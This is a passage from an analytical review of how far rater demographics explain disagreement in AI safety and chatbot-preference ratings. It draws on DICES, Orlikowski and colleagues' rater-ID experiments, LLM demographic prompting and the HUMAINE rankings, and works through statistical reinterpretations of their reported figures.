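The rater terms measure how much people still differ after the model accounts for their recorded traits. The standard deviation of these terms is about 0.85 in a model without demographics, 0.90 with the shifts in the table, and 0.81 with interactions.

The spread between raters rises from 0.85 to 0.90 when demographics are added to the model, probably because the sample changed. Adding information about the same raters should not noticeably widen the spread, but 44 raters did not report their ethnicity, and models that use ethnicity would normally drop them. The total prediction error also falls by 16%, close to the 17% of raters who would have been dropped. The 0.85 is therefore a poor baseline for measuring what demographics explain.

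Another way is to compare the shifts with the rater terms in the same model. The ethnicity shifts have a variance of about 0.29, weighted by the number of raters in each group, and the other recorded traits add less than 0.1. The rater terms have a variance of 0.81. Recorded traits would then account for about 30% of the stable differences between raters, and the other 70% would be between people with the same traits. The 30% is probably an overestimate, because the model estimated the shifts from these same raters, and small groups differ somewhat by chance.

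Homan and colleagues estimated how well their models would predict held-out ratings, and interactions improved the prediction by only about 0.0003 nats per rating. But this test holds out one rating at a time, so the model can still learn the rater term from that rater's other ratings. The test therefore doesn't measure how useful demographics would be for predicting a new rater's ratings.

### Tolerant and sensitive raters

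Sorensen and colleagues tested their value-profile method, described earlier for political surveys, on new raters from DICES-990. They used about 80 raters for training and 80 for testing.

| What the decoder knew about the rater | Usable information (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 71.8% |
| Country | 0.002 | 71.6% |
| All five recorded attributes | 0.002 | 71.6% |
| Which of 2 clusters | 0.064 | 75.6% |
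| Which of 4 clusters | 0.093 | 76.4% |
| Which of 8 clusters | 0.098 | 76.9% |
| The rater's own value profile | 0.074 | 75.7% |
| Four of the rater's ratings | 0.066 | 75.2% |
| Up to 16 of the rater's ratings | 0.105 | 77.0% |

Country was the most useful single attribute for predicting ratings, but it barely helped. Two clusters kept 60% of the usable information in the raters' own ratings, and four kept 88%. The gains in accuracy look small partly because about 70% of the verdicts are the same, so a model can predict them fairly well without any information about the rater.

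The descriptions of the two clusters differ mainly in general sensitivity to toxicity. One begins with "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior" and includes a narrow definition of toxicity and a belief that people are responsible for their own emotional reactions. The other includes a strong reaction to hate speech and sensitivity to even unintended harm. Both descriptions give weight to a speaker's intentions.

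With four clusters, these two profiles remain. One of the two new profiles is also very tolerant, but stresses resilience and context. The other is closer to a set of rules, under which direct insults and encouraging illegal or harmful acts are toxic, but playful banter need not be. With eight clusters, some profiles are about particular subjects, such as self-harm, race or sexual exploitation. Going from four clusters to eight adds only 0.005 nats, so these raters seem to differ mostly in how easily they object to anything, which could be a value or a response style.

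That would also explain why four clusters predict better than a profile written for each rater. To write an individual profile, the encoder has to infer the rater's tolerance from a list of examples. Picking the best fit from a few ready-made profiles is probably a more reliable way to measure a general tendency.

The algorithm used about 200 ratings on average to place a rater in a cluster, half of the roughly 400 that each rater gave in DICES-990. But four ratings given directly to the decoder were as informative as two clusters, so a developer would need far fewer than 200 to do better than by using country.

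Sorensen and colleagues report that the four clusters are spread almost evenly across gender, country, ethnicity, age and education, but they give no significance test. If the 160 raters were divided equally among the clusters, the share of Indian raters in each would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The even spread therefore rules out a close match between clusters and countries, but the clusters could still differ modestly in their mix of countries.

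### How both findings can hold

The multilevel model's own figures show how little a difference in averages may affect the make-up of clusters. Suppose two equally large groups differ by one of the shifts reported above, and people within each group vary with a standard deviation of 0.90. If everyone is then divided at the median into a sensitive half and a tolerant half, the groups overlap as follows:

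| Groups compared | Variance between raters explained | Share of each group in the sensitive half |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5% | 55% and 45% |
| Youngest and oldest | 9% | 63% and 37% |
| South Asian and White | 28% | 73% and 27% |

A gender difference of this size would be almost invisible in a chart of cluster membership, but it could still be real, as in the example of old and young raters at the start. The age difference would be visible, though most raters' clusters would still be hard to guess from their age.

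The difference between South Asian and White raters is too large to disappear in this way. If it were equally large in DICES-990, it should have appeared in the clusters, and country should have helped prediction, since many of the raters were in India. Neither happened, perhaps because the difference was smaller in DICES-990. The interaction model's estimate for men in the first phase, which used the DICES-990 conversations, put South Asian raters only 0.24 above White raters, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.69. The gap was 1.20 wider in the third phase, which is DICES-350. Sorensen and colleagues did not use DICES-350, so they left out the ratings with the largest difference between these groups. However, DICES-350 is itself limited, with only 21 Asian raters of any background.

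The decoder may also have missed some real differences because it learned from about 80 raters. That is enough to compare two countries, but some ethnic groups would have had only a few members. The near-zero result for demographics is therefore stronger evidence about country and gender than about small ethnic groups.

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) measured the overlap in DICES-350 without modeling each rater. They divided the agreement among members of a group by the agreement between members and everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that members agree with each other as much as with outsiders. To test for significance, they shuffled the demographic profiles among raters, as suggested above for the news clusters.

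| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Latine raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black raters | 0.193 | 0.181 | 1.06 |
| White raters | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Latine raters are the only ethnic group whose ratio is significantly above 1, but they agree with each other only slightly more than with other people. Asian women agree with each other less than with everyone else, so that group seems to include people with quite different standards.

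White men have the highest ratio, the only one in DICES-350 that remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute it to a strong preference for "safe", which White men chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for all raters. White men therefore lean towards the tolerant end of general sensitivity, the dimension that separates Sorensen and colleagues' clusters, though there were only nine of them.

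The same method found more consistent group differences in D3CODE, the dataset of offensive comments rated in 21 countries. Six of its eight regions had ratios significantly above 1, from 1.15 to 1.36. Agreement within those six regions was still only 0.12 to 0.14, in line with the small share of variance explained by region.

### Group differences on particular subjects

A group whose ratings match the average overall can still react differently to particular conversations. In one DICES-350 conversation, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when they returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe, and 8 were unsure. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans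 more sensitive to references to lynching.

The 34-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in four or five of the 350 conversations, and Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration. The explanation is plausible, but the example can't show how common such gaps are.

Even here, raters within each group disagree a good deal. Ethnicity explains about 11% of the variance among these 48 raters. Guessing "unsafe" for Black raters and the opposite for White raters would be right 67% of the time, compared with 52% for guessing the same answer for everyone.

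Averaged over all the conversations, Black and White raters hardly differ, with a shift of 0.13 that could easily be zero. Older raters generally say "unsafe" less often, but this reversed for the lynching conversation, which 67% of the oldest group called unsafe, compared with 55% of the youngest.

The multilevel model would miss such patterns because, apart from its terms for phase and severity, it applies the same ethnicity shift to every conversation. Homan and colleagues describe a version in which the shift varies between conversations, but none of the models they report includes this variation.

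An algorithm that sorts raters into a few clusters would also tend to miss ethnic differences that appear in only a few conversations, because it minimises the total error over all the ratings. If ethnicity explained 11% of the variance in one conversation out of 20 and nothing in the rest, it would explain only about half a percent overall. General sensitivity affects every conversation, so dividing raters by sensitivity reduces the total error much more. About 22% of the DICES-350 conversations concern race, and clustering raters on those alone would be a better test of whether ethnicity matters there.

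*AltRA-Test* (2026) shows that when developers use a language model as a rater, testing it against a single pool of people can hide its failure with one group. The test checks whether the model preserves the judgements that a pool of raters share. Four models passed when the DICES-350 raters were pooled, but only Gemma-3-12B passed separate tests for all 13 demographic groups. Gemini-3.1-Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed the test for Latine raters, the ethnic group with the highest internal agreement in Prabhakaran and colleagues' analysis. There were only 22 Latine raters, so this result needs confirmation in a larger sample.

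Research on AI-generated images also suggests that group differences depend on the content. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* used 630 raters, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. The groups differed significantly in how severe they considered the harm, but the differences varied with the type of violation and did not match those known from text. *Whose View of Safety?*, which covers 1,000 image prompts, also reports significant differences that depend on context, and calls demographics a crucial proxy for diverse viewpoints. Recruiting by demographics can help a developer find raters who will notice different harms, even if demographics predict an individual's ratings poorly.

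## Five text-rating tasks: demographic profile against individual identity

Giving a model raters' demographics can improve its predictions even if it learns nothing about demographic groups. Suppose only one rater in a dataset is an Asian woman in her late thirties with a graduate degree. Those four facts identify her, so a model can use them to learn how she rates, whether or not similar women rate the same way. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Beyond Demographics* that this effect explains most of the benefit their models got from demographics.

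### Four versions of one model

They combined five existing datasets, which together contain 147,648 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States:

| Task | Texts | Raters | Ratings per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | 1,993 tweets | 261 | 48 |
| Offensiveness | 1,500 Reddit comments | 262 | 50 |
| Politeness | 3,718 emails | 506 | 50 |
| Safety | 350 chatbot conversations | 104 | 350 |
| Sentiment | 14,071 tweets | 1,481 | 41 |

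Raters chose from three options on the safety task, which comes from DICES-350, and from five options on the other four tasks. All five datasets record the raters' age, gender, race and education.

Orlikowski and colleagues list 123 safety raters in their training and test sets, so they seem to have included 19 people whom the DICES researchers had excluded as unreliable. Anyone who gives the same answer to everything is much easier to predict from past ratings than from demographics, so including such raters could exaggerate the difference between the two approaches on this task.

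For each task, Orlikowski and colleagues trained four versions of Llama 3, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters, fitted with an output layer like that of a reward model. The first version received only the text. The second also received the rater's four attributes in words, the third received the text and an arbitrary rater number, and the fourth received all three. Because the number is arbitrary, it can help a model only if the model has been trained on that person's ratings of other texts.

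They scored the predictions with macro F1. For each option on the scale, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that option that are correct, and recall is the share of raters' actual uses of it that the model predicts. The two combine as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro F1 is the plain average over the options. A rare rating therefore counts as much as a common one. If half of all ratings on a five-point scale are "not offensive at all", a model that always predicts this is right 50% of the time, but its macro F1 is only 0.67 / 5 = 0.13.

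### Known raters and new raters

Orlikowski and colleagues split the data in two ways. In the first, they held out 20% of the texts for testing, so the model had already seen other ratings by the same people. In the second, they held out about 20% of the raters, such as 53 of the 262 who judged offensiveness. They trained each version 30 times with different random seeds and averaged the results. The average scores, published as charts, lie between about 0.20 and 0.50 on all five tasks, so even the best version was often wrong about individual ratings.

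For known raters, adding demographic attributes to the text improved the score in every task. Adding the rater number instead improved it much more, and adding attributes to the number made no substantial difference. The pattern was the same for intimacy and offensiveness with Mistral 7B, a model from another company, in place of Llama 3.

For new raters, adding the attributes to the text barely improved the model's predictions. Adding the rater number barely helped either, as expected, because the model had never seen those numbers. But if the model had learned from the known raters that, for example, older people find emails more polite, it should have been able to apply this to older people it had not seen.

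Orlikowski and colleagues also compared the distribution of predicted ratings for each text with the actual distribution. On the half of the texts with the most disagreement, predictions that used rater numbers came closest.

Some of the large gain from the rater number probably reflects response style rather than each person's values. Macro F1 gives heavy weight to rare ratings, which a model that sees only the text will seldom predict. A model that has learned that rater 72 often chooses "very offensive" can predict that option for rater 72 without learning what kinds of comment this person objects to. Response style also seemed likely to account for part of Deng and colleagues' clusters, which came from the same sentiment ratings.

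### How a profile becomes a name tag

Demographic attributes can help a model predict ratings from raters it has already seen, even if the attributes are unrelated to ratings. Suppose people differ in how high they tend to rate, independently of demographics, and a model learns the average tendency for each combination of age, gender, race and education. If k people share a combination, their average still accounts for 1/k of the variance in their individual tendencies, because each person is part of the average.

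With one person, the average is that person's own tendency, so it accounts for all the variance. With two people it accounts for half. The most common profile among the intimacy raters, White women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, has 16 people, so the share would be about 6%. For a whole dataset with P profiles and N raters, the expected share is

(P − 1) / (N − 1)

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) counts 48 demographic profiles among the 123 safety raters. By the formula, profiles could account for (48 − 1) / (123 − 1), or about 39%, of the stable differences between these raters by chance alone. That share would not help predict a new rater's ratings, because the new rater's own tendency did not contribute to the profile average.

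Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether their models were using profiles in this way:

1. They took the results for known raters and picked out everyone whose combination of the four attributes was unique in the test data.
2. For comparison, they picked out people with the most common combinations. They used the top five profiles for intimacy, offensiveness and politeness, the top three for safety and the top one for sentiment.
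3. For each set of people, they calculated how much the attributes improved macro F1 over the text alone.

The gains were largest for people with unique profiles. There was no consistent or substantial gain for people with common profiles, even though the model had many more examples of how such people rate. A real difference between demographic groups should have been easiest to learn from these common profiles.

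The comparison covers only unique profiles and the most common ones. Outside the sentiment task, Orlikowski and colleagues chose the common profiles so that the two sets would be similar in size, which implies that roughly a fifth of the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness raters had unique profiles. On the sentiment task, fewer than 86 of the 1,481 raters (under 6%) had unique profiles, so they are unlikely to account for the whole gain on that task. Profiles shared by two or three people would also partly identify individuals, but the experiment did not examine them separately.

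Orlikowski and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that shape their ratings more strongly. A model that learned this effect could not apply it to anyone else, because nobody else in the data has the same profile. The researchers still consider the name-tag explanation more likely, since rater ID numbers help the model so much.

Retraining the model with the profiles shuffled among the raters, as suggested above for the news clusters, would help separate the two explanations. A unique profile would still identify its rater but no longer describe them, so any remaining gain would have to come from identification.

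### Group layers and a conflicting result

Orlikowski and colleagues used a similar control in a 2023 experiment on toxicity. They took 111,780 ratings of social media comments by 5,002 people, about 22 each, and reduced them to "toxic" or "not toxic". Their baseline model had a shared language model, RoBERTa, followed by a separate output layer for each rater. A second version added a layer for the rater's group between RoBERTa and the output layer, so that all women, for example, shared one layer and all men another. In a third version, they randomly reassigned raters to groups of the same sizes.

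| Raters | No group layer | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Nonbinary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

These are macro F1 scores in percent. The results for nonbinary people varied by 6 to 7 points between runs because there were only 23 nonbinary people. None of the differences between models was significant, including when the groups were based on age, education or sexual orientation.

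Every rater in this test also appeared in the training data, so the test could not show whether group membership helps before a person has rated anything. The test also used one attribute at a time, and Orlikowski and colleagues suggested that single attributes might be too coarse. The 2025 experiment tested new raters and used four attributes together.

Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein found the opposite in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023). As Orlikowski and colleagues describe that study, the model predicted ratings less well with rater numbers than with the text alone, but better when demographics were added to the text. Orlikowski and colleagues offer no firm explanation, but suggest that future work look at differences between the datasets and the models. The model may have had too few ratings per person. It has to learn what each rater number stands for from that person's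 ratings, and with little data it may learn chance patterns instead. This is less likely with demographics, because each group combines ratings from many people.

They also mention a 2022 study by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, in which a model given both rater ID numbers and demographics did substantially better than one given demographics alone. That fits their own results, although the study did not test ID numbers alone.

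### Models built around demographic groups

The failure with new raters could be a fault of the model rather than a lack of information in the attributes. Xu and colleagues designed a model that gives demographics a larger role. It contains a pool of small networks called experts, one for each demographic group in the data. A gate looks at the text and at learned vectors for the rater and the rater's demographics, then gives each expert j a weight p_j. Only the two or three experts with the highest weights contribute to the prediction:

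output = Σ_j p_j f_j(x)

Here x is the combined input, and f_j is the output of expert j.

Xu and colleagues tested the model on the offensiveness, politeness and safety data, on ratings of doctors' communication with patients, and on the full set of toxicity ratings from which the 2023 experiment drew its sample. Its average error on toxicity was lower than every other model's for every demographic group. It also did well on offensiveness and doctors' communication, but not on safety, where the best model was a version of Llama trained using Orlikowski and colleagues' method.

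These results don't show how much the demographics contributed. Most of the test raters had also appeared in the training data, including 92% on offensiveness and 85% on safety, so the model had a vector for each of them. The competing model most similar in design also received the text, the rater's identity and the rater's demographics, so the improvement over it shows the benefit of the experts, not the demographics. Removing the demographics from the same model and testing it on new raters would give a clearer answer.

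Toxicity is the most promising dataset for trying this. Only 40% of its test raters also appeared in training, and its 17,172 raters might be enough for a model to learn small group differences. In the new-rater test, Orlikowski and colleagues' models learned from 86 to 1,036 raters.

Xu and colleagues also found that different experts specialised in different groups, most clearly by race on the politeness task. This is weak evidence that the groups judge politeness differently, because the gate receives the demographics directly and the training objective includes a term that encourages specialisation within demographic categories.

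*Learning Who Disagrees* (2026) also uses demographics in its model and reports a correlation of 0.75 between predicted and actual disagreement on DICES. Race and age received the largest weights among the demographic factors. But the correlation measures how well the model identifies conversations that divide raters, not how well demographics predict one new rater's verdicts. A conversation can also be divisive for reasons unrelated to race or age.

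The small gains with new raters may reflect small group differences. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variance in each of several datasets, including three that they also used. For labels of sexism in tweets, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* puts the figure at about 8% and finds that the tweet's content matters far more. Even 8% is not negligible. If labels split evenly and demographics divided raters into two equal groups, it would correspond to one group choosing "sexist" 64% of the time and the other 36%. But to use that difference, a model would first have to learn it from a limited number of people.

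### Asking a model to rate as a member of a group

Demographics might help a model reproduce the range of ratings in a whole group, even if they hardly help it predict an individual's ratings. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this on the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness data. They asked 23 open-weight models, which they hadn't trained on any ratings, to rate each text, first without a demographic profile and then as a member of a group, such as Black women. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the five options with the ratings that members of the group had given.

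Their measure is the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal, multiplied by how many steps along the scale it would have to go. They convert it to a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − distance / 4

Identical distributions score 1. Shifting all the probability by one step lowers the score by 0.25.

The demographic profile brought 10 of 11 base models, which are trained only to continue text, closer to the groups they were asked to represent. Among 12 instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two. Larger models matched human ratings better overall, but they benefited no more from the profile than smaller ones.

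For instruction-tuned models, the average combines opposite effects. A demographic profile moved them slightly closer to White raters and men, but further from Black raters, Asian raters and women. Similarity fell mostly on offensiveness ratings, where asking a model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.074. That drop is equivalent to moving 30% of the model's probability one step further on the rating scale from those raters' actual ratings.

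Occhipinti and colleagues also compared the change in a model's average rating with the real difference between each group and all raters. If the profiles worked perfectly, the two would be about equal. The table gives the figures for instruction-tuned models on a scale from 0 to 1, where adjacent options are 0.25 apart.

| Group | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: effect of profile | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: effect of profile |
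|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black raters | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| White raters | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Asian raters | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |

Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as the whole pool did, but the models gave higher ratings when asked to answer as women. Occhipinti and colleagues attribute such changes to stereotypes about who takes offence. When the models were asked to answer as Black raters, their ratings changed in the right direction but by about 50% too much.

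On politeness, profiles improved the match for a different reason. Without a profile, the models' average rating was 0.38, while people's was 0.58, so almost any upward change helped. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed. A profile can therefore improve the match with a group by correcting an error common to all groups.

The group comparisons rest on few ratings per text. The offensiveness data used here have about eight per comment, so a small group's "distribution" may be a single person's answer. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their group comparisons with samples of equal density and with a score based only on the most likely option. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) also found a closer match with White than with Black raters, across five datasets of offensive language.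 In that study, demographics explained only a fraction of the mismatch between models and people, and gender had no consistent effect.

Orlikowski and colleagues prompted models without training them as a baseline for predicting individual ratings. Adding attributes to the prompt mostly left the 8-billion-parameter Llama's performance unchanged or slightly worse, except on politeness, where macro F1 rose by about 3 points. Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) also stress the method's limits in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*.

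### Raters, words and the combination of the two

A rater's attributes may matter only for certain texts, as with the lynching conversation in DICES. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) looked for such combinations of attributes and texts in several datasets of harmful language, including the offensiveness ratings that Orlikowski and colleagues used. Their regression model includes raters' attributes, measurable features of the text such as the number of hateful words, and interactions between the two. It also gives each rater and each text its own baseline.

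The rater baselines matter because one person's ratings are not independent, as with the labels for comments about "canceled" celebrities. If personal tendencies account for 20% of the variance in ratings and each person rates 50 texts, then one person's ratings count as 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 4.6, independent ratings when estimating a group average. The 13,036 offensiveness ratings would then be equivalent to about 1,200 independent ones.

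With these baselines included, none of the raters' attributes had a clear effect by itself on the offensiveness ratings. The dataset's creators had reported such effects, and Maurer and colleagues think the added baseline for raters may explain the difference. They also found no clear effect of attributes alone in a dataset of hate speech ratings by 1,385 people. Their method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have missed weak ones.

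Two combinations of rater demographics and comment content stood out in the offensiveness data. Hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's, and men and women responded differently to comments that named particular people.

Orlikowski and colleagues' model received both the text and the rater's age, so it could in principle have learned the age pattern from the same dataset. But attributes barely improved its predictions for new raters. Either the effect is too small to improve many predictions, or the 183 people in the training set were too few for the model to learn it.

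## Chatbot preferences by age and by country

Differences between groups can be too small to predict one person's ratings and still change which chatbot a group likes best. The strongest evidence comes from HUMAINE, a study in which 23,404 people in the United States and the UK compared 28 models (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits people for research and supplied the participants, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that carefully balanced samples matter.

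Participants picked their own topic and talked to two unnamed models side by side, sending every message to both. After at least three turns, they chose an overall winner or declared a tie. They also compared the models on task performance, on communication style, on fluidity, and on trust, ethics and safety. The researchers recruited from 22 groups, or strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three American political affiliations and five British parties.

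### Group adjustments to a model's score

The analysis gives each model i a baseline score θ_i, plus an adjustment for each group. For a particular participant, the advantage of model i over model j is

η = (θ_i − θ_j) + (1/√3) × (Δu_i − Δu_j)

where Δu_i is the sum of model i's adjustments for that person's age, ethnicity and politics. The factor 1/√3 keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as one alone. The advantage then determines the probability of each outcome:

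P(i wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(j wins) = e^(−η) / Z

Here ν reflects how readily people declare ties, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Without ties, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the advantage doubled.

The model is hierarchical because a single number, τ, controls the spread of all the adjustments of one kind. If age makes little difference in the data, τ for age shrinks towards zero and so does every age adjustment, which keeps the model from overfitting to chance differences. Estimating the three kinds of adjustment together also helps separate, for example, the effect of being older from the effect of being conservative.

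A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among British people of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in the UK. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, came first in the older groups in both countries. Older people also declared more ties (12.5%) than the youngest group (9.7%).

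Some shift would appear even if every group had the same preferences, because the average ignores the direction of each shift, so chance errors don't cancel out. Each stratum supplied 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model. A raw win rate from so few comparisons has a standard error of about 4 points, although the hierarchical model reduces this noise. But the strata are similar in size, so chance is unlikely to explain why the shift for age is about twice as large as the others.

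It is less certain whether ethnic or political groups disagree more. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, which describes an earlier release with 27 models, reports moderate disagreement between ethnic groups and only a little between political groups. The later paper found more disagreement between political groups than between ethnic groups. *HUMAINE* also reports that the demographic differences were too small to fundamentally alter the top of the ranking.

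The model also assumes that age, ethnicity and politics have separate effects that add up. Petrova and colleagues checked this with tie rates rather than preferences between models. In the United States, the tie rate for every combination of two attributes was within 2 points of what the separate effects predicted. In the UK, the largest deviation was 8.5 points, for a combination of politics and ethnicity, but some of those combinations had very few comparisons. Black supporters of Reform UK, for example, made only 26.

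### How a small preference moves a model several places

Ranks don't show how strongly groups disagree. The paper's appendix gives the prior for τ, which is what the researchers assumed before seeing the data, but not the fitted values. At the prior's mean of 1/12, two age groups would typically differ by about 5 percentage points in how often they prefer one of two evenly matched models. The prior gives a 5% chance that τ exceeds 0.25, where the typical difference would be about 14 percentage points. These figures only show what the researchers considered plausible, because the nearly 24,000 comparisons could have moved τ well away from the prior.

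A small difference would be enough. For example, suppose the 28 models are evenly spaced and each wins 51% of decisive votes against the next one down, so that the best model beats the worst 75% of the time. Now suppose younger people like a mid-ranking model slightly more than average and older people like it slightly less, while all the other models' scores stay the same.

| Win rate against an equally good model, young and old | Places moved in each group | Variance in votes explained by age |
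|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 1 | 0.04% |
| 52.8% and 47.2% | 2.8 | 0.3% |
| 55% and 45% | 5 | 1% |

A shift of 2.8 places therefore requires only a 2.8-point change in the win rate. If the models were further apart, with the best beating the worst 90% of the time, the same shift would require 5.7 points, and age would still explain only about 1.3% of the variance. Real models are less evenly spaced. Petrova and colleagues found clear gaps between the top models, but many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a very slight preference can move one of these models many places.

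Reversals between groups, where one group prefers model A and another prefers model B, need the same caution. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured them in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, using HUMAINE and LMArena, a public site where anyone can vote between two chatbots. For the five most divisive pairs of models on LMArena, two groups with different prompt languages had opposite majorities 42% to 47% of the time. But if two models were equally good, chance alone would produce opposite majorities about half the time. These pairs were also the most extreme of 253, and the most divisive one had only 5 votes on Chinese prompts and 10 on Russian ones.

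Khalaf and colleagues also designed a method that chooses among several models at random, with probabilities set to protect the group that does worst. On held-out HUMAINE votes, the method raised the win rate in the worst-off ethnic group. The gain could come from real differences between groups, or from not relying on one model that happened to do well in the training votes.

Age has had a narrower effect outside HUMAINE. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Age affected ratings of helpfulness but not of toxicity, bias, sensitivity or emotional awareness. People aged 51 to 60 rated responses 40.6% less helpful than those aged 18 to 30. A figure like this normally describes odds in this kind of regression,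 so if half of the younger group rated a response as helpful, about 37% of the older group would. That gap would explain less than 2% of the variance.

### What HUMAINE data show about individuals

Prolific later tried to fit latent preference types and predict individual votes, neither of which the HUMAINE paper does. It used data up to June 2026 covering 51 chatbots and 23,707 people. According to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, it could predict which response a person would choose with at most about 66% accuracy, and adding latent preference classes did not help. Accuracy was limited partly because the study deliberately paired chatbots of similar strength, and choices between them are hard to predict.

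Prolific also reports that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge. The statistics behind this figure include the share of variation in how much people wrote in optional comments that demographics explain, and the association between demographic groups and three styles of judgement, which has a Cramér's V of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. The figure is easy to misread because these statistics don't measure which model people prefer.

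The styles describe how a person's overall choice relates to their verdicts on the four qualities. In about 42% of votes, the voter preferred the winner on nearly every quality. In 41%, the voter preferred it on only some qualities and rated the rest as ties, and in 17%, the winner lost on at least one quality. People tended to repeat their style across models and topics. So these data do contain latent types that barely match the recorded groups, but the types concern how people reach a verdict rather than what they like. They also can't predict a new vote by themselves, because a vote's style is known only after it is cast.

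Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek rank three to four places higher in the United States than in the UK, while Anthropic's Claude Opus models rank three to four places higher in the UK. Prolific's explanation is the same as in the example above: a small tilt in each person's preferences, averaged over thousands of people, can move a model past several others with similar scores. A developer choosing a chatbot for older or British users would therefore benefit from testing it with them, even though one user's age or country does little to predict that user's preferences.

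Another possible reason that latent classes didn't improve prediction is that the responses rarely differed in the values they expressed, so people with different values had little opportunity to choose differently. HUMAINE compares responses that models give with their default settings, and people declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time.

### Traditional and secular responses in five countries

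Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, tested this explanation in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They prompted a language model to write responses that expressed different values, then selected and labelled the responses by hand. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived two of the scales they used from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

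The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or personal advice, with four responses to each. Two responses represented opposite ends of a value scale, one was balanced, and one was the default response from Meta's Llama 3.3. For example, if someone was struggling with a loss, one response might suggest turning to their faith for support and another might say that healing takes time. About 70% of the prompts used the Inglehart–Welzel scales.

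The researchers scored each choice 0 for a traditional response, 0.5 for a balanced one and 1 for a secular one, then averaged each person's scores. They did the same for survival and self-expression. Scores varied widely within every country, but the distributions looked much alike across countries. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these dimensions do not explain variation between countries for everyday prompts, and suggest that the prompts were not political enough. The World Values Survey, by comparison, asks about God, abortion and national pride. In D3CODE, region explained up to a quarter of the variation in moral concerns. The contrast between the two results also suggests that national differences in stated values need not carry over to choices between chatbot responses.

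The spread within countries is harder to interpret because each score is based on very few choices. A participant saw about seven prompts for each scale, and the main analysis excludes choices of the default response. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, which leaves about three choices per scale. Someone who picked at random among the other three responses would have a 37% chance of scoring on the traditional side and the same chance of scoring on the secular side, so much of the apparent variety could be noise. Scoring each person separately on two halves of their prompts would show how much of it is stable.

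The default response itself divided the countries more clearly:

| Country | Share of choices that went to the default response |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

With about 60,000 choices per country, sampling error can't explain a 26-point gap. Differences in values may not explain it either, because everyone outside the United States, except half of the Indian sample, read translations. Country is still a weak predictor. It explains about 3% of the variance in whether a person picks the default, and knowing it raises the accuracy of the best guess from 51% to 57%.

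### Candidate responses that are too alike

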